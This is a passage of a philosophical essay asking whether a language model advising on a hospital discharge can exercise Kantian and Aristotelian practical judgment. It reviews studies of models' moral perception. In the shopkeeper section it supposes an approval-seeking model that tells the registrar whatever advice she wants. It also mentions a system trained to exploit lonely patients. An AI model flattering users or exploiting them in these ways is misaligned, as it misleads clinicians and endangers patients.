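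Kant returned to the argument in his essay "Theory and Practice" (1793). Applying a theory takes an act of judgment, and rules can't fully guide that act because applying each rule would require another, to infinity. Some theoreticians can therefore never become practical (8:275). He mentions physicians and lawyers who did well in their schooling but are at a loss when asked for an expert opinion. In *Experts, Practitioners, and Practical Judgement*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2007) points out that Kant wrote the essay to challenge the view that practitioners can do without theory. Sometimes, he thought, the practitioner judges well but the theory is incomplete, and the practitioner should then complete it from further experience.

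In the *Anthropology* (1798), Kant says that judgment comes only with years, and that we call its growth maturity (7:199). Aristotle attributed the young's poor judgment to their lack of experience of particulars. Kant's reason is that teaching works by conveying rules, and the regress shows that more rules would not help.

The regress is a good objection to a program that contains only the hospital's discharge rule. The program takes its value for "support at home" from the box on the form, so whoever ticked the box applied the rule before the program started. But computers in general do not get stuck in the regress, because a processor executes an instruction without having to interpret it. Kant's argument proves that something other than a consulted rule must end the chain, but not that only a human faculty can do so.

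A language model at least attempts the step that the form leaves to a person. In the advice labeled Cited, it takes a nurse's free text and treats the husband's question as relevant to whether his wife has support. Even if the network is following an enormous rule made of its learned weights, nobody consults those weights to find out whether the husband is disoriented.

Training a network on examples resembles Kant's account of how judgment improves. He calls examples the "go-cart" of judgment, after the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. He also thought examples could do harm, because people who rely on them get used to treating rules as formulas and lose sight of the principle. Critics who suspect that a language model matches new cases to familiar phrases have a similar worry. Kant would also insist that examples sharpen a talent the pupil already has, which leaves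 open whether training could produce that talent from nothing.

### Judging an act that does not exist yet

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant defines judgment in general as thinking of a particular as contained under a universal, such as a concept, rule or law (5:179). Judgment is *determining* if we already have the universal and place the particular under it, and *reflecting* if we have only the particular and must look for a universal. The Judicial Power Project's *Past, Present and Future*, which discusses these definitions in relation to the work of judges, describes determining judgment as found everywhere in daily and institutional life. Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, illustrates the difference with a tree. Someone who knows what trees are applies the concept when he sees one. The first time he saw a tree, he had no such concept and had to form it by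 comparing the object with others.

Ticking the box for home support is a determining judgment. When a ward sister senses that something is wrong between the patient and her husband but can't yet say what, her judgment is closer to reflecting. Neither description quite covers her decision about what to do next, and O'Neill's account of practical judgment starts from that problem.

In *From Principles to Practice*, O'Neill (2018) argues that practical judgment is neither determining nor reflecting, because both of those kinds of judgment presuppose a particular to classify. When the sister decides how to handle the husband, her act doesn't exist yet. In a passage quoted by Dunn, O'Neill writes that "we cannot pick out future act-tokens". An act-token is a particular act that someone performs at a certain time, while an act-type is a kind of act, such as speaking to a carer. In *Normativity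 and Practical Judgement*, O'Neill argues that the difficulty arises because norms are always indeterminate, whereas acts are particular and determinate. For example, "Find out whether the husband can cope" does not settle who should speak to him, whether his wife should be there, or how to ask an old man what day it is without humiliating him. The sister's act will settle these details in one specific way, possibly a bad one.

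In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that the law can prescribe only the maxim of an action (the principle on which someone acts), not the action itself (6:390). The law therefore leaves some latitude, and ethics leads to questions that only judgment can decide (6:411).

Dunn agrees that practical judgment looks forward but thinks O'Neill gives up too much of Kant's theory. Kant writes of bringing "an action possible for us in sensibility" under a rule (5:67). Dunn argues that a possible action can be given to us in thought even though it has not happened. He sets out practical judgment as a syllogism. The major premise is a moral principle, the minor premise places a possible action under the concept of good or evil, and the conclusion is that I should or should not do it. Reason supplies the principle, but the power of judgment must supply the minor premise by comparing the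 imagined action with the principle. On this view, practical judgment is determining, and reflection helps to make the determination. *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens* (2026) similarly distinguishes practical reason, which derives an action from an abstract principle, from practical judgment, which assesses whether an action falls under one.

The dispute affects how much the hospital learned from its trial. All 100 cases were over, and agreeing with a panel about finished cases is the sort of judgment O'Neill calls theoretical. A system could do that very well and still be very bad at thinking of something to do. Yet in Cited the system proposes that someone assess the husband, an act nobody had mentioned. Proposing and evaluating a possible act is a large part of practical judgment if Dunn is right, but if O'Neill is right, the system has still left the act to whoever approaches the husband.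 A consultant who gives the same advice by telephone also leaves the act to someone else. O'Neill's point distinguishes advising from acting better than it distinguishes machines from people, since a robot that approached the husband would also have to do it in one specific way.

O'Neill also holds that we will never find "practical algorithms" to resolve moral and political issues. The regress supports her if an algorithm is a procedure that leads from a principle to a particular act without judgment. A trained network is an algorithm in the computer scientist's sense but not in this one, so her claim does not settle what a network can do.

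### What comes into view before any principle

Under Kant's best-known test of an action, the Formula of Universal Law, we must act only on a maxim that we could at the same time will as a universal law (4:421). Suppose I need money and plan to borrow it by promising to repay it, knowing that I will not. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and I could not borrow anything by making one. My maxim therefore fails the test (4:422).

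Kant's test applies to a maxim, and a maxim contains only what the agent has noticed. A registrar who has overlooked the nurse's line might act on the maxim of sending home patients who are fit and have a carer, to free beds for sicker people. She could will that every hospital do the same, so she passes the test honestly, even though she is about to send a woman home to a man who may give her the wrong tablets.

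Barbara Herman addresses this problem in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) with what she calls rules of moral salience. These rules pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention, for example that someone is in need or that a remark would deceive, but they do not themselves impose duties or prescribe actions. On her account, we acquire them in childhood as part of learning to live with others. They shape what we notice, so when we form a maxim, it usually already includes the morally relevant features. For Herman, the rules express respect for persons as ends in themselves, and people can criticise and revise what their community taught them if it fails to do so. For example, a society that taught its doctors not to notice the pain of certain patients would have bad rules of salience, however well the doctors followed them.

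The regress may begin again here, since a rule to attend to people in danger is useful only to someone who can recognise danger. Herman can reply that rules of salience are less like written instructions than like a speaker's knowledge of grammar, which guides her without her consulting it. The title of Herman's 1997 lectures, *Moral Literacy*, suggests a similar comparison with reading, since a literate person cannot look at a familiar word and see only marks. Particularists would drop the rules altogether. Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu, who offers a limited defence of particularism, argues against the claim that rules are essential to moral perception.

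If Herman is right about how people acquire this sensitivity, a language model might be able to acquire part of it, because much of what adults tell children and one another about need, insult and danger is in writing. It is harder to see how a model would acquire the respect for persons that these rules are supposed to express.

Her account also shows a limit of attempts to program Kant's test directly. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns the Formula of Universal Law into an axiom of a formal logic, with a proof calculus and theories of action, causality and agency. The aim is to build artificial agents that can derive moral norms for concrete situations without anyone first listing all our moral intuitions. This is an advantage over a long list of dos and don'ts, which will always run into conflicts and exceptions. But a proof starts from a description of the action. If the description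 omits that the husband seems confused, the proof cannot take this into account, and the logic has no way to detect the omission. A language model might be able to supply the description and leave the logic to check the maxim, but the model would then be doing the part for which Kant thought we need judgment.

### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anybody else (4:397). His customers get honest service, but honesty is also profitable in a busy trade, and we have no grounds for thinking that he acts from duty, or even out of fondness for his customers. He acts in conformity with duty, but for the sake of profit.

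Kant objects in the preface that right action of this sort is a matter of luck, because a motive that isn't moral will sometimes lead to what the moral law requires and often to the opposite (4:390). The shopkeeper loses his reason to charge a fair price when a tourist who will never return comes into an empty shop. The reason in the advice labeled Friday fails in the same way on a Tuesday.

Kindness can also lead someone to act wrongly. Herman imagines someone who, out of sympathy, helps a person struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. That person may be a thief. Sympathy moves the helper to assist someone who is struggling, but does not make him ask whether he ought to, as a concern for duty would.

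The rewards that developers use in training are only loosely comparable to the shopkeeper's profit. The shopkeeper expects his profit and sets his prices to get it, whereas reward scores adjust a network during training, and a finished model advising on a ward usually receives none. In this respect, training is more like an upbringing. Still, it might produce a model that aims at approval and gives the registrar whatever advice she seems to want. Such a model would resemble the shopkeeper, and its advice would go wrong on the evening when she was desperate for a bed.

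But the shopkeeper does exercise judgment. He recognises the child as a customer to whom his pricing policy applies, and he foresees how a reputation for cheating would hurt his business. Kant would call this prudence. As Dunn explains, Kant reserves the word "practical", in its strict sense, for judgments that rest on a moral principle. Finding the means to an end that we happen to have requires only knowledge of causes and effects, so it belongs to theory. In this strict sense, neither a shopkeeper setting prices nor a doctor choosing an antibiotic makes a practical judgment. Few people who ask whether a machine can judge have such a narrow meaning in mind. The shopkeeper shows that an agent can judge soundly without acting from duty, so whether a machine judges is a separate question from whether its acts could have moral worth.

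Duty would also be an awkward condition to apply to hospital staff. Kant admits that experience never gives us a certain case of someone acting purely from duty, since the "dear self" may always be behind even the noblest motive (4:407). He distinguishes the *legality* of an action, its mere conformity with the law, from its *morality*, which requires that duty also be the incentive (6:219). A hospital can check the legality of what a registrar or a machine does, but it has no reliable way to check whether either acted from duty.

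### Persons and things

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that to impute an action is to regard someone as its free cause, or author (6:227). He defines a person as a subject to whom we can impute actions, and a thing as something to which we can impute nothing (6:223). If a faulty pump gives a patient the wrong dose, we look for the person who set it or failed to maintain it, because the pump is not the author of anything.

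Kant infers that a person is subject only to laws that he gives himself, alone or together with others. The moral law is the same for every rational being, so we cannot make it up as we like. It binds me because my own reason gives it to me, not because a king or a god commands it.

Like Aristotle's account of voluntary action, this definition does not require a person to accept responsibility. Kant comes closest to the idea of acceptance in his account of conscience, which he compares to an inner court where we accuse ourselves and pass sentence (6:438). So he supports the third condition in premise 1 only indirectly. Others must be able to hold a judge responsible, and she must be able to hold herself responsible, but she need not be willing to do so on a given occasion.

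Kant holds that imputation requires freedom, and he uses machines to illustrate what falls short of it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he rejects the idea that we are free as long as the causes of our actions lie inside us. That would be the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat that moves by itself once wound up (5:97). He then turns to the automata of Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor who had built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck. Kant imagines a human being as such an automaton with self-consciousness added. It would think, but it would be deluded if it took its own spontaneity for freedom (5:101).

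Here Kant is describing what we humans would be if the chain of causes in time were the whole truth about us, so the passage is not a verdict on artificial intelligence. He does not deny that the chain exists. He says that with enough insight into a man's way of thinking and his circumstances, we could calculate the man's future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and still maintain that he is free (5:99). A critic therefore cannot show that a language model is unfree, in Kant's sense, merely by pointing out that we can compute its output or explain it completely as arithmetic.

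Kant holds that our awareness of the moral law reveals our freedom. He imagines a prince who threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person (5:30). The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, because he is aware that he ought to. Only the person who has to decide has this evidence. A language model can also write that it could refuse, but it learned to write from people who say such things about themselves, so the sentence is weak evidence of any comparable awareness. Kant does not offer a test that we could apply from outside, and his readers have usually assumed that other human beings are free because they resemble us.

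### Kantian arguments about machines

Most of the Kantian literature on AI concludes that machines cannot be moral agents. In *Kantian Agency and the AI Question*, Kumar poses the problem in terms of persons and things. Çilingir (2024) argues that intelligent machines cannot become moral agents in Kant's sense. In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) hold that a Kantian machine is not feasible. In their view, duty in machine morality would have to go together with freedom of the will and with happiness, since Kant thought that humans naturally pursue happiness as an end.

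Their point about happiness is weaker than their point about freedom. Kant says that all dependent rational beings want to be happy (4:415), but he also insists that the moral law holds for every rational being, not only for humans. A being with no inclinations against the law would have what he calls a holy will, and "ought" would be out of place for it because it would already will what the law requires (4:414). A machine that did not want happiness might never experience duty as a constraint, but that alone would not stop it from being a moral agent, so the case against machine moral agency has to rest on freedom.

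Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues for a similar conclusion about language models without relying specifically on Kant. He holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and attributes its actions to itself, and whose thoughts are about things in their own right. A sentence on paper is about something only because people use it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's output. He adds that random sampling does not turn an output into a choice. Kant would have agreed, since he thought a will without any law would be absurd (4:446). Keshet also argues that learned mappings from inputs to probabilities fully characterise how the models operate. A Kantian should be more careful here, because the eclipse passage allows for a complete causal account of a human being who is nevertheless responsible. Keshet's argument must therefore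 rest on his claims about commitment and aboutness.

White's *Autonomous Reboot* takes up a different problem, which Ryan Tonkens raised in 2009 for people who want to build a Kantian agent. An artificial moral agent on Kant's model would have to be rational and free, but its builders want it to be perfectly ethical, not just reliable. If freedom includes the ability to do wrong, the agent cannot be both free and perfectly ethical. Kant himself refused to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the law (6:226), and a holy will is free although it never chooses wrongly. So a guarantee of good conduct does not necessarily rule out freedom. Kant would instead be troubled that the guarantee comes from the builders, when it ought to come from the agent's own reason.

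The same worry applies however developers instil values in a system. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, describe the two approaches that researchers usually distinguish. Roughly, developers can write principles into the system (top-down) or let it learn from cases (bottom-up). Either way, someone else has chosen what the system will value. People get their first ends from others too, but a grown child can come to think her parents were wrong about something and live differently because of it. A language model can criticise its developers' guidelines if a user asks, often quite well. It is much less clear that it could adopt or reject them for reasons of its own, which is roughly what Kant means by giving oneself a law.

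Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts that AI systems may not be the agents Kant had in mind, but thinks it hasty to conclude that Kant's ethics is irrelevant to them. He argues that a system can be aligned with Kantian principles without having moral agency. If he is right, developers can ask whether a system's advice fits a maxim that everyone could adopt, and leave aside whether the system is free. Kant's distinction between legality and morality gives this approach some support, because an action can conform to the law even when the motive of duty is absent. Such conformity does not make the system a person, but Sanwoolu's argument does not require personhood.

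People satisfy these requirements in different combinations. The shopkeeper judges well and we can impute his prices to him, but he does not act from duty. A conscientious registrar in her first week may act from duty and be responsible for everything she does, yet fail to see that the husband's question matters. A language model could be a third kind of case. It might apply the hospital's rules soundly to patients unlike any it has seen, and so have something like the talent that ends the regress. Yet we could not truthfully say that it acts from duty, or impute the advice to it. A defender of premise 1 who rests her case on responsibility would then have to explain why the model's skill in applying rules isn't enough for judgment.

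Kant has an argument that might help her. In the *Groundwork* he says that reason cannot knowingly take direction from outside in its judgments, because the subject would then attribute the verdict to an impulse and not to reason (4:448). To judge at all, we have to regard ourselves as the source of the principles by which we judge. If he is right, the talent for applying rules is less separate from freedom than it seemed. Suppose the ward sister realises that she favoured discharge mainly because she wanted her lunch. She can no longer treat that verdict as her judgment, and she looks at the file again. If the registrar tells the system that it advised against discharge only because it was Friday, it too will probably produce a new answer, perhaps a better one. For Kant, the sister is taking back something she had regarded as her own. The system's second answer may come only from a longer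 input, and the registrar cannot tell from its wording whether the system has taken back a judgment or just processed more text.

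## Perceiving what matters in a situation

Premise 2 of the argument is that the system does not perceive what matters in the situation. Aristotle thought that experience teaches people to see this, and Herman thinks we acquire the ability in childhood as rules of moral salience. Neither had to specify exactly which abilities perceiving includes, because people who have one usually have the others. A language model may have some of these abilities without the others, in which case two people can read the same advice and disagree about whether the model perceived anything.

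### Four things perception can mean

Lawrence Blum, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, imagines two passengers, John and Joan, sitting in a subway car with no free seats while a woman stands near them holding two full shopping bags. John is aware of her but pays her no particular attention, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John's eyesight is fine, but the woman's discomfort does not stand out to him, so he never gets as far as deciding, callously or otherwise, to stay seated.

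With a few additions, the example separates four abilities, each more demanding than the last:

- *Classifying.* If Joan asks John whether the woman looks uncomfortable and whether that matters, he looks up and says yes to both.
- *Noticing.* Joan picks out the woman's discomfort without anyone asking, from among the adverts, the noise and the other passengers.
- *Seeing as a reason.* Joan takes the discomfort to count in favour of offering her seat. A cartoonist sitting opposite might notice it just as quickly and see only a good subject for a sketch.
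- *Being moved.* The discomfort gets Joan out of her seat, or at least makes her uneasy about staying in it. A tired commuter might agree that it is a reason to stand up and feel no pull at all.

The term "moral perception" usually covers both noticing something and seeing it as a reason. In the discharge case, the system in Missed fails as John does. Almost any current model would say that a carer's confusion matters if the registrar copied out the nurse's line and asked, but this system never raised it. We can't tell from Friday whether the system overlooked the line about the husband or processed it and left it out. In Cited, the system notices the husband's question and offers it as a reason, which is at least the outward form of seeing it as one. The advice doesn't show whether the woman's danger moved the system.

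### Attention

Blum's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Iris Murdoch* is about the British philosopher and novelist (1919–1999) who argued that moral philosophers had thought too much about choice and too little about vision. "I can only choose within the world I can see," Murdoch wrote. She called the effort of seeing well *attention*, a word she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and described it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

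Murdoch's main example is a woman, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar, undignified and tiresomely juvenile, but always behaves well toward her. Murdoch adds that D has moved away or died, so nothing M does can affect her any more. M comes to suspect that she herself is jealous and a snob. She makes herself look again, and D gradually comes to seem refreshingly simple, spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch thinks M has done something morally important, although her behaviour has not changed.

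If this is right, much moral perception may never show in what a person does. But M's change stays hidden in the example only because nobody asks her about D. If her son had asked for her honest opinion before and after the change, he would have heard two different answers.

Accuracy isn't enough for Murdoch either. In one of her novels, Julius King sees other people's vanity very clearly and uses what he sees to harm them. He notices far more than John does on the subway, but he is a much worse man. A company could likewise train a system to detect which patients are lonely so that it could sell them things. Even if the system did this very well, we would not want to call its attention just or loving.

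According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murdoch thought the main obstacles to such attention were self-absorption and fantasy, which she blamed on the "fat, relentless ego". A registrar who wants to go home, for example, has a motive to skim the nurse's notes. A language model presumably has no shift to finish and feels no jealousy, so it may be free of the obstacles that worried Murdoch most. Blum objects that she neglected another kind of obstacle, the stereotypes of race, class, age and so on that people absorb from their society without choosing to. A model trained on what people write is exposed to these too. If its training texts treat forgetfulness as normal in old men, it might pass over the husband's question for much the same reason as a careless human reader.

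### Silencing

McDowell's influential article *Virtue and Reason* (1979) combines all four abilities into one. McDowell argues that a kind person reliably acts kindly because the situation requires it, not from blind instinct like that of a lioness defending her cubs. She must therefore be aware of the requirement, and McDowell calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". He adds that she needs no further incentive, such as a good reputation, so the sensitivity explains her action by itself. He concludes that virtue is this sensitivity.

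McDowell follows Aristotle in rejecting the objection that two people could see exactly the same thing in a situation and only one of them act well. The person who fails to act does see something, but a desire to do otherwise has clouded his appreciation of it. For someone who sees the situation as a virtuous person does, the requirement *silences* the considerations on the other side, so they don't count even as weaker reasons. When a brave man sees that he is needed, the danger is no reason in those circumstances for him to run, so he doesn't weigh it against the need.

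Suppose that keeping the woman in hospital would take the registrar an hour of telephone calls at the end of her shift. A merely self-controlled registrar feels the pull of going home and overcomes it. For McDowell's virtuous registrar, the hour has no bearing on the question. This is fairly plausible for telephone calls, but much less so for the sicker patient who is waiting for the bed, since his need is a moral consideration too and should still count. Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, rejects silencing even as an account of the fully virtuous. She argues that acting virtuously can involve a loss and that a wise person recognises it. A registrar who misses her daughter's school play to make the calls has lost something, and recognising this does not make her less virtuous.

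Silencing is also a strange test to apply to a machine. If the system's advice omits the registrar's telephone calls, we cannot tell whether the system silenced that consideration or would never have given it weight. McDowell's silenced considerations are ones that would otherwise appeal to the person's will, so the idea applies only to something with a will. The test also excludes many people. Someone who notices the husband's confusion, sees it as a reason and reluctantly keeps the patient in hospital has still made a judgment, so a defender of premise 1 should not require silencing.

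McDowell's account of learning is more useful to the defender. We teach people a moral outlook through a few examples and some talk about them, without ever stating a complete rule, and they somehow go on to new cases. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, continues correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. No number of correct steps guarantees the next one. With people, McDowell thinks, our confidence rests on a common human nature and shared forms of life. We have less of that to rely on with a language model, so its 95 agreements with the panel are weaker evidence than a new doctor's would be, and its performance on cases unlike the ones people usually write down matters more.

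### Finding the features in a cluttered story

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the morally relevant features of such cases for themselves. They thought earlier tests had made this too easy by *pre-highlighting* those features. The writer of a test story usually keeps the details that matter, cuts the rest, uses words such as "steal" or "lie" that already suggest a verdict, and ends with an explicit dilemma. Readers also expect the details a storyteller mentions to be relevant. A pre-highlighted discharge case would say that an elderly woman depends on her husband for her medicines, that he shows signs of dementia, and that the hospital must decide whether sending her home is safe, so a model would have to do little more than classify the case.

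The first of their two experiments used 12 published stories of this kind. In one, a reviewer with many followers finds that a product is poor and may harm its users, and has to decide whether to say so. For the second experiment, they wrote 12 new stories that avoided loaded language and included irrelevant details. In one, Ethan, a cat rescue volunteer, visits a family to see whether they can have a cat. The irrelevant details include recent rain, a train and Ethan's build. The family's three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him, but the story never uses the word "neglect". Ethan reports that the home is not suitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

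Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) and a group of lay people answered the same questions, which covered five dimensions of moral competence. Each respondent listed up to five features that the character should consider, divided 100 points among them by importance, gave a reason for each, said what the character should do, and said what else it would help to know. Professional philosophers joined the second experiment. Other people, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one on each dimension.

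The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as the reward models in training. They set the lay people's score at zero, so a positive score means that assessors tended to prefer the language model's answer. The scores for identifying the relevant features were:

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no significant difference |
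| o1 | +0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five dimensions. On the new stories, three models did worse at identifying features, and two of these, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighting them. By the formula, assessors would prefer Claude's list to the lay person's about 53% of the time on the published stories and about 41% on the new ones. The models did about as well as lay people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better at saying what further information would help.

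This looks like John on the subway, who reasons well enough once somebody points the woman out. But the human answers had an advantage. For both the published and the new stories, Kilov and colleagues collected four to six lay answers per story and kept the best, judging partly by how persuasive its reasons were. From each model they kept the first answer. This difference cannot explain the reversal by itself, because the models did well in the first experiment despite it. However, the second experiment used new human answers, and if these happened to be better, every model's score would fall. The assessors also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. In both experiments, the assessors may have responded partly to style, because people and models write differently.

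The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any dimension. Perhaps training in moral philosophy does not help people see what matters in a story. That would fit Kant's view that learned people often lack judgment. Or perhaps the philosophers' answers were better and the lay assessors could not tell, in which case the scores measure persuasiveness more than moral relevance.

The new stories also do not quite test noticing. The instructions told every respondent to look for features the character should consider, and explicitly told the models to look for morally relevant ones. The hospital's system, by contrast, received a file and a request for advice about discharge. Finding the children's thinness after being told to search for moral features is harder than classifying it, but easier than what Joan did.

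### Distractors and newer models

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested emotional distractors instead of clutter. They collected 60, half short texts and half images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They placed these before questions from existing moral tests and measured how the probabilities of the models' answers changed.

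Unpleasant texts made one Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the right action in simple cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. They made a Gemma model about 48 points more likely to call other people's everyday behaviour wrong. Verdicts on longer disputes from an internet forum also changed, but in no consistent direction. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce these effects, and it made them worse in some models.

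These results tell us little about the system a hospital would buy. Most of the models had only three or four billion parameters, and the one large model, GPT-4.1, consistently showed smaller effects. People are distractible too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although philosophers and psychologists dispute what such experiments show. We still credit these people with judgment. No people answered the same questions with the same distractors, so we cannot say whether the models were more distractible than people.

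The written reasoning of one small model, Qwen3 4B, is more revealing than the averages. After reading about an earlier experience with an untidy roommate, the model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood, and that this might influence the decision. It was predicting what someone in that mood would do, but the task was to choose what to do. The model noticed the roommate but failed to see reasons correctly, because it treated a fact that might explain bad behaviour as one that bears on how to behave.

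*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) later reached a more optimistic conclusion than *Discerning What Matters*, although four of the five people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one. They tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 generated cases called MORPH-1K. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then listed them again with noise added: one of Shaw's distractor texts, some irrelevant details in the story, or an unrelated conversation beforehand. A model that perceives what matters should give much the same list every time.

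To compare the lists without human or machine judges, the researchers used a network that turns each text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. They measured the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which has a maximum of 1. They matched each feature in one list to the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the similarities. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while clean and noisy lists for the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Noise often changed the number of features but seems to have had little effect on their content. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model included as a check, scored much lower, and in several conditions its clean and noisy lists were no more similar than lists for unrelated cases.

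This is good evidence that the models resist noise, but there are two reasons to be careful about calling it perception. First, an average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists eight features of the discharge case, and with noise it drops only the husband's confusion. If the other seven still match at 0.85 and the closest match for the missing one scores 0.61, the average is (7 × 0.85 + 0.61)/8, or 0.82. The model would pass even though the omission would lead to the patient being sent home. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to register such changes. Second, as they also point out, a model that gave the same vague list for every case would be perfectly stable and have no sensitivity at all.

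The other reason is that the wording of the cases already marks what matters morally. The researchers scored the stories with a dictionary of morally loaded words, rejected those that scored too low and preferred those that scored highest. Irrelevant details dilute these words but don't remove them, so a model can still follow them. Ethan's story had lost most of them. The newer models may well do better than older ones on stories like his, but MORPH-1K does not show this, and there seem to be no published tests of this kind on models released since the summer of 2026.

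### What never reaches the file

In all these experiments except the one with images, somebody had already put the situation into words. The same is true on the ward, where the nurse heard an old man ask what day it was, among everything else visitors say in a morning, and thought it worth writing down. So she did some of the noticing in Cited. If she had been busier, the file would not have contained that line, and even the best reader would probably have sent the patient home.

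*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on situations shown in video rather than described by a narrator. Its 1,853 multiple-choice questions are based on short videos from cameras that people wore during ordinary activities, and are about what the wearer should do next and why. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wearer should help but also avoid getting stuck. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Always choosing the same option would have scored about 25 percent.

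When the researchers went through the models' reasoning on 100 of the tasks, they found that more than 70 percent of the errors were about norms, such as choosing an action that made no sense in the setting or putting the wrong norm first. They traced fewer than a quarter to perception in the ordinary sense of making out what was happening in the videos. The models could often identify the mud and the hiker but still fail to recognise what the situation called for. These results fit well with Aristotle's distinction between the perception we need in practical matters and the kind that sees colours.

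The models also did worse when they received a written description instead of the video. GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8 to 21.0 percent. Another model had written the descriptions, and the answering model had no access to details they left out. The hospital's system similarly depends on what the ward's notes include.

These figures are a poor guide to current systems, since the models date from 2025 or earlier and received one frame per second without sound. They may also overstate human performance, because Rezaei and colleagues kept only questions whose answers human checkers could agree on, and all the checkers lived in the United States. Still, the gap between people and even the best model was large.

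Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, describe a similar failure, which they call a failure of contextual judgment. A student uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy and gets a clear, logical recommendation that is wrong for the place, where the electricity is unreliable, vaccines cannot be kept cold and people do not trust the programme. However, we don't know what the student told the system. A human expert who received the same request by email would not have perceived the power cuts either, but she would have asked where the clinics were. Recognising that information may be missing is a part of perception that does not require being there, and several models did better at it than lay people in the 2025 experiments, at least when someone asked the models what was missing.

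### Would better detection be enough?

If "perceive" in premise 2 means classifying, the premise is already false. If it means noticing, the premise is an empirical claim about particular systems. It would be weakened if next year's model did as well as a good ward sister on all of these tests, and the trend is probably against it. The hospital could check its own system more directly than any of these studies. It could submit ordinary files with the ordinary request for advice, never mention morality, and change one line at a time. In one version, the nurse's line is missing. In another, the next patient's visitor is the one who keeps asking what day it is. The system should object to the discharge only when the confused man is in charge of this woman's tablets.

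A third version could test whether the system sees the husband's confusion as a reason, beyond merely noticing it. The husband is just as confused, but a daughter who is a district nurse lives with the couple and handles all the medicines. A system that has only learned to associate confused relatives with delayed discharge will object as before, while one that sees the confusion as a reason should drop or soften its objection, because the daughter removes most of the danger. Seeing a fact as a reason involves grasping what it is a reason for and what would cancel it, and over enough cases this shows in the outputs. Whether the system reached those outputs on the basis of these considerations is a further question.

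Being moved is also partly observable. When the registrar says that she badly needs the bed, we can see whether the system gives way at once or repeats the warning and suggests telephoning the daughter. There may also be evidence inside the network. Shaw and colleagues mention 2026 work by Sofroniew and others, who found internal representations in a language model that become active in situations associated with particular emotions. Those related to desperation may drive the model toward unethical actions. Such representations can therefore influence the model's behaviour, though this is far from concern for a patient.

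A critic may answer that perception, as she means it, requires the woman's danger to matter to whoever perceives it, and that no output, however good, can show that it does. If this is her view, the critic cannot also use the failures of 2025 as evidence for premise 2, because she would not accept good results as evidence against it.

The critic also needs to explain what the missing element does. If it would make a difference in some possible case, a good enough test could in principle find that case, and if it never would, the patient is just as safe without it. The critic might accept this and reply that patients want more than safety. Murdoch's M owed it to D to see her justly even when nothing could come of it, and the patient may want someone to care whether she gets home safely, as well as to get the decision right. That is reasonable, and it may well require consciousness. But her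 wish is about how others regard her, and it doesn't show that an adviser without such concern has failed to judge.

A consultant at the end of a long run of night shifts could read the nurse's line, see at once that the woman should stay, and ask someone to assess the husband, yet feel nothing about either of them. Her colleagues might worry about her, but they would not say that she had failed to make a judgment. If she did make one, then a defender of premise 1 can require a machine to notice the husband's confusion and see it as a reason, but cannot fairly require it to feel anything.

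## Experience and training data

Premise 3 of the argument is that the system does not weigh what matters in the light of experience. Philosophers used to reach much the same conclusion about computers without mentioning experience. They argued that computers cannot judge because they only follow written rules, and nobody can write good judgment down as rules. This was a serious objection to the programs of the 1970s. But a language model learns from examples, as an apprentice does, so anyone who still denies that it can judge has to say what the apprentice gets from years on the job that the model does not get from its data.

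### Rules that run out

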